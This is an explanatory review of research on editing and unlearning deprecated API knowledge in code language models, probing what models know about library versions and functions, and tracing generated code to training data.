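### Ten methods on real deprecated functions

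Lin and colleagues put these tests into a benchmark called EDAPIBench, with over 70 deprecated functions from eight Python libraries and more than 3,000 edits. They tried ten methods on Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeGemma and DeepSeek-Coder, which have 3, 2 and 1.3 billion weights. The main score is the percentage of one-line completions that contain the right function. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder, including AdaLoRA-L, a method the team developed afterwards:

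| Method | Effectiveness | Generalisation | Portability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.7 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 99.3 |
| ROME | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 43.8 |
| MEMIT | 6.5 | 6.7 | 4.8 | 91.4 |
| PMET | 5.9 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 96.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 7.1 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 85.2 |
| FT-L | 58.4 | 48.8 | 16.2 | 96.9 |
| LoRA | 24.0 | 17.4 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1 | 89.5 | 71.4 | 49.2 |
| GRACE | 97.8 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 99.2 |
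| A-GRACE | 96.2 | 88.3 | 47.6 | 97.8 |
| MALMEN | 53.8 | 48.6 | 42.9 | 61.2 |
| AdaLoRA-L | 98.2 | 90.8 | 74.3 | 88.1 |

GRACE learned the original prompts almost perfectly but very little else. ROME and related methods failed even on those prompts, although they do well on short factual sentences. In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025), ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer in more than 99 per cent of cases on two standard sets of facts.

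According to Lin and colleagues, the reason is that a half-written function has no subject to serve as the key, so they had to use all the code before the call as the key and the line with the call as the value. The lack of a subject also makes the function hard to trace. They took the layers to edit from earlier benchmarks, though using other layers made little difference in preliminary tests.

AdaLoRA was the best of the ten at changing the target, but after an edit, about half of the unrelated completions no longer contained the same function as before. AdaLoRA-L tries to prevent this by editing fewer layers. It gives each layer $i$ a score:

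$$S_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}}\right)^2$$

$L$ is the model's error on the tokens of the new function's name, and $w_{ij}$ are the layer's $n$ editable weights. A high score means small changes to the layer would strongly affect whether the model writes that name. AdaLoRA-L freezes the layers that score high for all functions and edits only the layers that matter mainly for the target.

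This raised specificity from 49.2 to 88.1 per cent in Qwen2.5-Coder, from 51.2 to 85.8 per cent in CodeGemma and from 55.0 to 80.0 per cent in DeepSeek-Coder. General coding ability also held up. Qwen2.5-Coder solved 46.9 per cent of HumanEval, a set of small Python problems, before editing, 46.3 per cent after an AdaLoRA-L edit and 36.6 per cent after an AdaLoRA edit.

The score measures sensitivity rather than storage, so it doesn't establish that the edited layers are where the model stores knowledge of a particular function, as Lin and colleagues describe them. Hase and colleagues had also already found that edits can succeed in layers where tracing found little. When Lin's team froze more of the shared layers, specificity rose but portability fell, which suggests that the separation is incomplete. Using the new function in unfamiliar code evidently depends on the same layers as general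 coding.

Getting the name right is also only part of the task. In unfamiliar functions, models edited with AdaLoRA-L wrote the right name in 74 to 84 per cent of cases, but the whole line matched the original programmer's in only 10 to 21 per cent. A different line can still be correct, and models of this size rarely match more than 30 per cent of lines anyway. But a correct call to `torch.linalg.svd` also needs the right arguments, and testing one line can't show whether later code treats `Vh` as if it were `V`.

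The team also compared AdaLoRA-L with ReplaceAPI, a tool that leaves the model unchanged. It scans the output for deprecated names, cuts the text at the first one, inserts the new name and lets the model continue. This gave the right name in about 97 per cent of unfamiliar functions. Lin and colleagues say AdaLoRA-L handles the arguments better, because on the prompts used for editing it matched 64 to 92 per cent of whole lines and ReplaceAPI matched only 13 to 23 per cent. However, the edits had trained the models on those same lines, and in unfamiliar functions ReplaceAPI matched slightly more whole lines in all three models. AdaLoRA-L's lead is therefore better explained by the models having memorised the lines than by their having learned the new signature.

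### Programs that have to run

Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, tested edits by running complete programs. They invented 140 changes to Python functions, so that no model could have seen the new versions in training, and built an environment in which the changes were real. Their changes are of five kinds:

| Change | Original | New version |
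|---|---|---|
| Different name | `tuple(iterable)` | `create_tuple(iterable)` |
| Extra optional argument | `all(iterable)` | `all(iterable, strict=False)` |
| Extra required argument | `heappush(heap, item)` | `heappush(heap, item, log)` |
| Different order | `isinstance(x, int)` | `isinstance(int, x)` |
| Different result | `max(nums)` returns a number | `max(nums)` returns the number and its position |

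The team applied seven of the ten EDAPIBench methods to CodeLlama, CodeQwen1.5 and DeepSeek-Coder, each with about 7 billion weights, using 2,040 problems. They measured Pass@5, the probability that at least one of five attempts passes all of a problem's tests. The ranges cover the three models, all of which started at 1.00:

| Method | One edit, new uses of the function | One edit, other functions | Successive edits, new uses | Successive edits, other functions |
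|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.64–0.69 | 0.83–0.93 | 0.52–0.58 | 0.81–0.95 |
| FT-L | 0.63–0.68 | 0.80–0.92 | 0.26–0.42 | 0.33–0.40 |
| A-GRACE | 0.62–0.66 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.02–0.61 | 0.00–0.95 |
| MALMEN | 0.44–0.57 | 0.61–0.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PMET | 0.25–0.65 | 0.37–0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ROME | 0.26–0.55 | 0.36–0.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT | 0.23–0.58 | 0.28–0.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

After one edit, Pass@5 on new uses fell from 1.00 to between 0.23 and 0.69. Part of this drop comes from the changed environment. The starting score evidently comes from programs that ran with the original functions, and even an unedited model would fail in the changed environment whenever it made an old call. GRACE hardly affects unfamiliar prompts in EDAPIBench, so its scores of 0.64 to 0.69 may be close to the score without any edit. If so, ROME and MEMIT, which scored much lower in two of the models, made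 those models worse at new uses.

The scores for other functions need a similar correction. Every model started at 1.00, so the test includes only problems that the model had solved at least once in five attempts. In a fresh set of attempts, the model would fail some of these even without an edit. With a single attempt, CodeLlama passed 71 per cent before editing, 70 per cent after a GRACE edit and only 27 per cent after a MEMIT edit.

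Many of the passing programs didn't use the changed function. To measure this, Chhetri and colleagues looked only at problems for which the unedited model had used it. With FT-L, CodeLlama's Pass@5 on these problems was 0.40, with 0.17 from programs that adopted the new version and 0.23 from programs that worked around it. With GRACE, the two parts were 0.13 and 0.28. One task was to add up a number's odd factors. The unedited program searched only up to the square root, but after a PMET edit to `math.sqrt`, CodeQwen tried every number up to the number itself. This gives the right answer but is very slow, and the tests used numbers too small to show this. A programmer may be happy with some workarounds, but they aren't evidence that the model learned the new version.

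In a final test, the researchers tried to rule out workarounds by choosing tasks that only the changed function could do. No method scored above 0.20 on any model. The test had only ten problems, two for each of five functions. For one function, the change was an optional argument that left old calls valid, so a model that had learned nothing could still score 0.20 by solving that function's two problems.

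Applying edits one after another drove scores close to zero for most combinations of model and editing method, even on problems that didn't involve a changed function. After successive PMET edits, CodeQwen produced only repetitions of `defdefdef`. Python can accept this as a variable name, so the output compiled but failed every test. GRACE held up best, as expected, since it doesn't alter the weights.

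### Why the two studies give different impressions

Chhetri and colleagues didn't test AdaLoRA, which gave the most encouraging result in EDAPIBench. The two studies mostly agree on the methods they both tested. In both, locate-then-edit methods do badly on code, and GRACE preserves the model's other behaviour but its edits carry over poorly to new prompts.

The tests also differ in difficulty. EDAPIBench's main score counts a line as correct if it contains the right name, while a program has to work from beginning to end. The two teams also use "generalisation" differently. Lin and colleagues mean a reworded version of the same code, while Chhetri and colleagues mean a different problem, which is closer to "portability" in EDAPIBench.

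Prior knowledge probably also matters. PyTorch introduced `torch.linalg.svd` well before the EDAPIBench models' training cutoffs, so an edit may only have to make the model favour a name it learned in training. `create_tuple` was not in any model's training data, and the edit also had to work against what the model had learned from the many programs that use `tuple`. In Lin and colleagues' results, portability was slightly lower for six functions that their maintainers deprecated after DeepSeek-Coder's cutoff than for the rest, which is weak evidence that prior knowledge matters.

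Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, provide the missing test of AdaLoRA-L on a large scale. The team includes some of the researchers behind EDAPIBench. They used thousands of prompts covering about 80 deprecated functions:

| After large-scale editing with AdaLoRA-L | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | StarCoder2 3B | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions with the deprecated function | 33.5% → 0.8% | 28.3% → 0.4% | 30.2% → 0.5% |
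| Completions with the replacement | 19.6% → 88.0% | 13.6% → 36.1% | 16.2% → 80.0% |
| Unrelated completions that kept their function | 43.0% | 56.6% | 43.3% |
| HumanEval problems solved | 51.8% → 4.3% | 31.7% → 7.3% | 57.3% → 0% |

The old names almost disappeared, but the model also lost almost all of its ability to program. Confining edits to a few layers protected the rest of the model in EDAPIBench, but not here. This failure makes the two sets of results much more consistent, since even the best method in EDAPIBench failed once there were many functions to correct.

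### Removing the old name without prescribing a new one

Part of the trouble may be that the edit aims to replace one name with another. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model completed the same code five times. It used the deprecated `torch.norm` once, its replacement once, and functions such as `torch.abs` to solve the problem the other three times. Pushing the model towards one fixed answer suppresses those other solutions too.

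They therefore tested *machine unlearning*, which makes the old name less likely without specifying what should replace it. Their best method, gradient difference, trains the model to avoid its completions with the deprecated function and to favour other completions it had already produced for the same code. In Qwen2.5-Coder, the share of completions with the old function fell from 33.5 to 5.4 per cent. The function stayed the same in 95 per cent of unrelated completions, and the HumanEval score barely changed. However, the share with the replacement function rose only from 19.6 to 35.3 per cent, and it barely increased in the other two models. Unlearning also worked less well for functions deprecated after the training cutoff. In StarCoder2, 16.0 per cent of completions still contained such a function afterwards, compared with 3.5 per cent for functions deprecated earlier.

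A model that stops using a deprecated function doesn't necessarily use its replacement instead. Tran, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs*, measured this on prompts used for unlearning. One method cut StarCoder2's use of deprecated functions from 57.4 to 11.7 per cent, but the share of completions with neither the old function nor its replacement rose from 35.4 to 69.7 per cent. When the researchers added a second training objective that rewards the model for preferring the new version of a line to the old one, use of the replacement rose from 18.6 to 51.6 per cent. HumanEval scores stayed a little below those of the original model.

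### Results on larger models

These code models all date from 2024 or earlier, and none has more than about 7 billion weights. Recent work on larger models is more encouraging, but it concerns short questions and answers.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, trace much of the earlier failure to the order of training. Researchers had usually trained a model on one fact until the model learned it, then moved on to the next, and the later facts overwrote the earlier ones. With 1,000 facts, switching to ordinary training, which goes through all the examples repeatedly, was alone enough to raise AdaLoRA's success in Llama 3 8B from 3.8 to 90.5 per cent.

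Yang and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-72B 100,000 facts by training it in batches and changing only one matrix. The model gave the new answer in 99.8 per cent of cases, and in 57.6 per cent when the questions were reworded. Its average score on general tests fell only from 64.8 to 62.5. They could teach a model new answers by changing almost any layer, which agrees with Hase and colleagues' results.

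External memories have improved too. *HoReN* (2026) describes one that kept working through 10,000 edits in models with up to 32 billion weights, although it handled reworded questions less well in one of them. In the same tests, GRACE answered at most 3 per cent of reworded questions correctly. AlphaEdit's overall score in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.82 after 2,000 edits to 0.10 after 5,000. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports a method that stayed stable through up to 2 million edits, while the performance of several older methods fell to almost nothing at 20,000 or fewer.

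*Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) explains that the most capable models replace the single feed-forward layer with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and use a *router* to choose which of them process each token. This complicates editing because ROME's formula assumes a single associative memory, while an edit to these models has to deal with many, in combinations that change from token to token.

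None of these large-scale tests involved a library function. The answer to a factual question is usually a name or short phrase, and a model passes if it produces that answer.

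## How much can be learned by questioning the model?

Anyone can question a model, even a closed one, because questioning doesn't require access to the weights. A programmer can ask what replaced `torch.svd`, or cut a program off just before the call and see what the model writes. Researchers call this *knowledge probing* when they do it systematically. (Classifiers trained on a model's activations are also called probes, but they do require the weights.) Questions can reveal a great deal about what a model will write, but they are less reliable as evidence of what it has stored.

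### What one answer shows

A model can answer correctly by guessing. Asking repeatedly for the default value of `full_matrices` doesn't rule this out, since a model that always guesses True will be right every time.

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. Many tests use *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most probable next token, and the right answer may be among the less probable ones. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes models that gave the right answer only in rare attempts. Further training that rewarded those attempts made the answers reliable, although it added no new facts. A hint can also help a model produce the right answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) supplies the first token of the right answer and lets the model produce the rest. As a control, it also supplies the first tokens of wrong answers that are of the same type and were equally probable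 before the hint.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate missing facts from facts that a model fails to recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, wrote ten questions about each, and collected eight answers per question from 13 models. If $g(q)$ is the share of right answers to question $q$, their definitions for a fact $f$ are

$$\text{encoded: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for some } q \in \mathcal{E}_f, \qquad \text{known: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for all } q \in Q_f$$

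The set $\mathcal{E}_f$ has two prompts, both containing the original Wikipedia text up to the answer. The set $Q_f$ has four questions without that text. Two follow the direction of the original sentence, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two reverse it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

By these definitions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but couldn't directly recall between a quarter and a third of those. When the models could reason before answering, they still couldn't recall 11 to 12 per cent. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because a fact needs only one success to count as encoded but four to count as known. But Gemini 3 Pro also failed more often on facts from rarely visited pages. It had encoded 99.5 per cent of facts from popular pages and 94.5 per cent of those from rarely visited ones. Of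 the encoded facts, it recalled 84.6 per cent of the popular ones and only 63.3 per cent of the rare ones.

Recall also depended on the direction of the question. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of encoded facts when asked directly and 74 per cent when asked in reverse. With multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder for any of the models, so they could recognise answers that they failed to produce. With a programming library, a model might be able to name the replacement for `torch.svd` but not the function that `torch.linalg.svd` replaced.

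Calderon and colleagues compared questions that closely followed the source text with more natural versions of the same questions and found no significant difference in 104 statistical tests. These tests compared overall results, so rewording a particular question may still change the answer. The surrounding text made much more difference than the phrasing. All the facts came from Wikipedia, so these results may not hold for rarely used function arguments.

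### Right answers that a model almost never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared what models write with what their activations contain. They used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights. For each question, they collected 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They then measured knowledge as the share of pairs ranked correctly:

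$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one}}{\text{all pairs of one right and one wrong answer}}$$

An external score for an answer uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, such as the probability of writing that answer, or of writing "True" when someone asks whether it is correct. An internal score comes from a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. If the internal score ranks the answers better than every external one, the model has *hidden knowledge* in this sense.

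One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called B58. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Candidate answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Internal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines (wrong) | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis (wrong) | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
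| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The internal score had a higher $K$ than the external scores for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its $K$ was 40 per cent higher than that of the best external score, ranging from 14 per cent higher for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. The comparison somewhat favours the internal score, because only the classifier was trained on labelled answers. Gekhman and colleagues kept the facts in the test questions out of that training, so the classifier can't simply have learned the answers, but it may have learned general signs of a correct one.

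For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. In 7 to 9 per cent of all questions, depending on the definition, the model never produced the right answer, but the classifier ranked it above every wrong candidate. Someone who could only read the model's answers to these questions would have concluded that the model lacked the facts.

The same experiment also shows that a single right answer is weak evidence of knowledge. For 44 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 1,000 answers was right, but an answer picked at random was right only 13 per cent of the time. The answer with the highest internal score was right 24 per cent of the time. In many cases, then, the sample contained the right answer, but neither the model's probabilities nor its activations distinguished it from the wrong ones. The researchers suggest that the model may have produced these right answers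 by chance.

### Code models as knowledge bases

Since 2019, researchers have queried language models like databases, using fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "Alan Turing was born in ___". Zhuo, Du and colleagues (2023) applied the method to code in *Pop Quiz! Do Pre-trained Code Models Possess Knowledge of Correct API Names?* They collected 79,754 functions from more than 8,000 Python libraries and hid one token of each function's *fully qualified name*, which includes its library and module. One quiz was `numpy.___alg.multi_dot`, where the missing token is `lin`.

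The best of ten code models filled in about 30 per cent of the blanks correctly at the first guess, and the right token was among the first 50 guesses in over 70 per cent of cases. The models were small by later standards, most with about 125 to 140 million weights. GPT-3.5, which was not built for filling in blanks, got 16 per cent of function calls right at the first guess in a smaller sample.

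Small changes in the surrounding code altered the answers. Programmers usually import the pandas library under the short name `pd`. After `pd.HDF`, one model's top prediction was `Store`, which is correct. When Zhuo and colleagues changed the short name to `IT`, its top prediction became `5`, although the short name doesn't affect what the library contains. Across all such quizzes, unusual short names lowered that model's score from 24 to 20 per cent.

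Other researchers used the model's knowledge without measuring it first. *Let's Chat to Find the APIs* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 as a "neural knowledge base" for finding Java functions. A programmer might ask for a way to return a stream from a generator, and the model would generate a question about what kind of values the stream should contain before recommending a function. The model could handle requests that a hand-built database didn't cover, but its output was noisy and somewhat random, so the researchers used a database of Java functions to guide the questions it generated. This improved the ranking of the recommended functions by 16 to 19 per cent, depending on the measure.

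Researchers later tested whether models' knowledge was current. In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from eight Python libraries. In two of the PyTorch pairs, `torch.lstsq` replaced `torch.gels` in 2019 and `torch.linalg.lstsq` replaced `torch.lstsq` in 2021. The team found 9,022 real functions that called a deprecated function and 19,103 that called a replacement, cut each off before the call, and had seven models continue the code.

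All seven models had trouble with deprecated functions, but the rate at which they used these functions differed significantly between the two groups of prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the code around the call, which looks different in old and new programs. A model's rate of deprecated calls therefore depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the model. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that 37.4 per cent of the API calls GPT-3.5 generated were deprecated, but the figure could have been quite different for the same model with another set of programs.

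### LibEvoBench: which version does the model know?

The most detailed test so far is LibEvoBench, by Cipollone and colleagues. Large projects often stay on an old release of a library for years, so a model has to know more than the newest functions. The benchmark has about 124,000 questions on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. Its inventories contain 11,386 different functions, methods, classes and properties. Cipollone and colleagues report over 16,000 APIs, but that figure adds the totals for three tasks, so anything that appears in two tasks counts twice.

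| Task | What the model receives | What it has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| API calling | An unfinished program from GitHub, sometimes with a description of the function or the library version | The missing function, or its arguments if the prompt names the function |
| API identification | A module, a version and a description with the name removed | The function's name |
| Signature recall | The function's full name and a version | Its arguments, from memory |

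Signature recall comes closest to testing what a model has learned about `torch.linalg.svd`. But the scoring uses only argument names, so a model can give the wrong default value for `full_matrices` and still get full marks.

The inventories make it possible to classify each mistake automatically. If the right answer involved `torch.linalg.svd`, the three kinds of error might look like this:

| Error | Meaning | Example |
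|---|---|---|
| Invalid | A real function in that version, but the wrong one | `torch.svd` |
| Anachronistic | A function or argument from a different version | The argument `driver`, for a release that didn't have it yet |
| Unknown | Something that no tracked version contains | `some`, an argument of the old function |

A deprecated function that is still in the library and its documentation counts as invalid, not anachronistic, so a low rate of anachronistic function names is no evidence that a model avoids deprecated functions.

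The main score, called SEUS, rewards models that do equally well on functions that stayed the same and functions that changed. For each version $v$, the team combines the score on stable functions, $S_v$, with the score on evolving ones, $E_v$, and then subtracts two penalties:

$$B_v = \frac{2 S_v E_v}{S_v + E_v}, \qquad \text{SEUS} = \text{average}(B_v) - 0.5\,\sigma - 0.5\,A$$

$\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $E_v$, which measures how much the score varies between versions, and $A$ is the rate of anachronistic errors on evolving functions. The final figure is an average over libraries and tasks. For GPT-5.4, the combined score is about 89, and the penalties of 2.0 and 1.0 bring it down to 86.0. These are the results for seven of the thirteen models:

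| Model | Stable functions | Evolving functions | SEUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.8 | 71.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 63.3 | 54.7 | 52.6 |

All thirteen models did worse on evolving functions overall. Cipollone and colleagues call the gap consistent across tasks and libraries, but GPT-4.1 and several other models did slightly better on the evolving NumPy functions in the API calling task.

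The gap also widened with newer releases. In PyTorch, GPT-5.1 scored 7.5 points lower on evolving functions than on stable ones in the oldest release, and 24.8 points lower in the newest. The training cutoff doesn't explain this, since GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 all have cutoffs later than every release in the test and showed the same trend. The team attributes the trend to the smaller amount of code that had accumulated for newer versions by the time of training. This fits the simple account in which training favours the most frequent continuation.

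### Does it help to name the version?

Adding a description of the missing function to an unfinished program raised scores by 10 to 20 points. Also adding the version number made almost no difference. On PyTorch's evolving functions, the version number changed three models' scores by −0.1 to 1.6 points, or by 1.7 to 2.8 points when the models could reason first. Cipollone and colleagues conclude that the models have no separate knowledge of versions that the number could activate.

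The test may be too weak to support such a broad conclusion. It scored only the function's name, and in this task the models rarely chose a function that was missing from the target version. The rate was about 1 per cent or less for most models and libraries, so giving the version number could prevent few such errors. Versions matter more for arguments, but the signature questions always included the version, so the results don't show how the models would have answered without it.

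Those signature questions give better evidence of confusion between versions. When a function's signature had changed, generally 6 to 14 per cent of the arguments that models listed belonged to another version of the function. For the strongest models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 4 to 7 per cent. A further 6 to 42 per cent appeared in no tracked version, although some of these may work because certain functions accept arguments that their signatures don't list.

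Agents can look functions up, but Cipollone and colleagues argue that they do so only when they notice a gap. One of their tests gives this some support. When they gave Sonnet 4.6 a web search tool for 16,444 PyTorch questions, each of which named the version, the model never used it. However, the instruction to output only the missing code may have discouraged searching. An agent that can run a project's tests would also notice some mistakes that go unnoticed in this setup. The researchers leave tests of complete agents to future work.

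The newest model in the benchmark is GPT-5.5, from April 2026, and there seem to be no published results for later models. The gap narrowed considerably between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, so newer models may well have narrowed it further. Using a larger model of the same generation helped less. In the Qwen3.5 family, larger models scored higher, but their scores fell just as steeply towards the newest releases.

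### Letting the model suggest the questions

LibEvoBench can only test functions that are in its inventories. *Knowledge crawling* instead uses the model's answers to choose the next questions. The researcher picks a starting subject and asks the model for facts about it as triples, such as (Paris, capital of, France). Each new name in the answers becomes a subject for another round of questions.

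The first large crawl, GPTKB, used GPT-4o-mini and started with the engineer Vannevar Bush. It produced 101 million statements in 27 hours and cost $3,500. The next version used GPT-4.1, a closed model from OpenAI, and cost over $14,000. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) examined that version, which has over 100 million statements about 6.1 million subjects, in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*.

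Crawling a closed model can answer some questions about it better than asking the model directly. ChatGPT gave no useful number when asked how many individual people it knew, while the crawl contained about 1.2 million. The dates in the crawl also fit OpenAI's stated training cutoff of 1 June 2024. Of the 232 deaths that the crawl dated to 2024, very few were from June or later.

The crawl is a poor reference work. Ghosh and colleagues sampled statements from each round and used another language model to compare them with search results. The model classified 75 per cent as true, and 80.5 per cent as true or plausible. It was given only short extracts from five web pages, so it may have rejected some true statements about obscure subjects. Accuracy did not fall in later rounds, even though fewer of their subjects were well known. The team checked 50 unverifiable statements by hand and found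 that 32 had a real subject but the wrong answer. One listed William McKinley as the representative of the wrong Ohio district.

The crawl is also inconsistent. If A is married to B, then B is married to A, but GPTKB had both statements for only 16 per cent of marriages. For siblings, it was 23 per cent. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 directly for the missing statement for 100 marriages, it gave the right name in 9 cases, no name in 13 and a wrong name in the rest. They conclude that the model can't judge that such relations work both ways. Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-4.1 may instead be able to pick out many of the missing names in a multiple-choice question, but not produce them when asked in that direction.

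No crawl comparable to GPTKB exists for library functions. Mistakes of this kind would be easier to detect in code, because a program can check a function's name and arguments against the installed library.

### Does the crawl ever finish?

Both large crawls ended because the researchers stopped them. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) tried smaller topics to find out whether a crawl can run out of new names. It used GPT-4.1-mini to crawl three topics ten times each: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and the German stock index DAX 40. All 30 runs ended within a few hours. The Babylon runs produced about 1,670 names each.

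Other runs didn't end. In Italian, German and French, the Babylon crawl was still going after 96 hours, mostly producing slightly different descriptions of the same things. Llama 4 Scout had produced 440,000 names by then, including Iraq's central bank, which was founded in 1947. Another model kept adding a syllable to a king's name and treating each result as a new person.

Even the crawls that ended gave different lists. When two runs on Babylon used identical settings, on average only a third of all the names they produced appeared in both lists. Some of the differences were only in wording, such as "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk", and the overlap was larger for well-known names. A crawl that ends has therefore still missed names that a second run will find.

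### Estimating what the questions missed

It is possible to estimate the size of the missing part without finding it. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen. If many species appear only once in a sample, there are probably many more that haven't appeared at all. In its simplest form, the number of new items expected from asking as many questions again is

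$$n_1 - n_2 + n_3 - n_4 + \dots$$

Here $n_1$ is the number of items that have appeared exactly once, $n_2$ the number that have appeared twice, and so on. Suppose a programmer repeatedly asks a model to name PyTorch functions, and 40 appear once, 15 twice, 5 three times and none more than three times. Asking the same number of questions again should reveal about $40 - 15 + 5 = 30$ new functions. This formula becomes unstable for predictions much further ahead, so Li and colleagues used a smoothed version.

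Researchers asked nine models for mathematical theorems 30,000 times, 20 theorems at a time, and checked the names against reference sites. ChatGPT-4o named 702 real theorems and ChatGPT-3.5 named 868, but the researchers estimated that ChatGPT-4o knew more in total, 1,189 against 1,064. They say that models typically express 20 to 50 per cent of their estimated knowledge, although 21 of their 36 figures for theorems and diseases are above 50 per cent.

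The estimate covers only what the same prompt would eventually produce. It excludes a theorem that the model never lists but could explain if someone named it. The method also counts names, and a model that can name `torch.linalg.svd` may not know what the function returns.

### Why there is no complete list

One prompt is enough to show that a model can give a fact, provided it does so reliably and the answer is hard to guess. Showing that the model lacks a fact is harder, because a researcher would have to rule out every other prompt that might produce the answer. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), which introduced GPTKB, treats its result as a lower bound because better prompts may exist. Strictly, the lower bound applies only to the true statements in that result.

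Researchers can't try every prompt, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ different prompts of just ten tokens. They can only find what their chosen prompts reveal. LibEvoBench's roughly 55,000 signature questions covered 67 per cent of PyTorch's public API, and its unfinished programs covered 30 per cent. Each function appeared in only a small sample of the programs that might use it. A model can complete `torch.linalg.svd` correctly in every sampled program and still write `torch.svd` in `svd_basis`.

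A longer list of questions wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a model can combine stored facts as well as repeat them, and it can guess a function's name from the pattern of similar names. A model that has learned how to add can answer more sums than anyone could ask, without having stored each answer separately. Its answers show how it responds to the questions asked, but they can't be counted as entries in its memory.

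## Can generated code be traced to the code the model learned from?

Suppose a model writes `U, S, Vh = torch.linalg.svd(A)` and a developer wants to know where the line came from. The line can be related to a training document in three ways. It may *match* the document, meaning the same words appear in both. The document may have *caused* the line, meaning a model trained without the document would have written something else. The model may also *cite* the document, for example when the developer asks for a source.

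One of these relations often holds without another. For example, the model could give a correct link to PyTorch's page about the function even though it would have written the same line without that page. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *contributive attribution*, the search for data that shaped a model's behaviour, from *corroborative attribution*, the search for sources that support what it wrote.

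Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Data Trail* that a model's weights don't link back to its training text. Researchers therefore have to search the text itself or experiment on models. Most of these methods need a copy of the text, which few companies publish.

### Exact matching

OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) is a search tool that finds word-for-word matches between an OLMo model's answer and the model's whole training text. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the OLMo models together with their training data. For the largest OLMo 2 model, the training text has 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

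Reading all of it for every answer would take far too long. The tool therefore uses a *suffix array*, an index that lists every position in the training text in the alphabetical order of the words that follow. Identical passages end up next to each other, and the tool can look them up much as a person finds a word in a dictionary. It then works through these steps:

1. Find every stretch of the answer that appears in the training text and isn't part of a longer match.
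2. Multiply the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch, and keep the stretches with the lowest results, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. These tend to be long or unusual.
3. Fetch up to ten documents for each stretch, at random if there are more.
4. Rank the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the prompt and the answer.

The first three steps took about 4.5 seconds for answers that averaged 458 tokens. In one example, the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool showed web pages containing the same words. The user can open the original address of most such pages and judge whether the site is reliable.

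The tool's matches can't run past a full stop or a line break, which suits prose better than code. Python statements normally end with a line break, so the tool can't match a whole function at once. It would probably also split `U, S, Vh = torch.linalg.svd(A)` at both full stops.

An exact match shows that the words were in the training text. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching document as the cause of the answer or as evidence that the answer is true. For example, a web page may quote a false statement only to correct it, and the search would still return that page.

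### Why a match may not identify a source

Python programmers constantly write lines like `for i in range(len(items)):`. Any large collection of code contains this loop many times, under many licences, and none of the programmers invented it. If a model writes the loop, a search can list matching files, but nothing in the line indicates which of them it came from. The model would almost certainly have written the same line if any one of those files had been missing from its training data.

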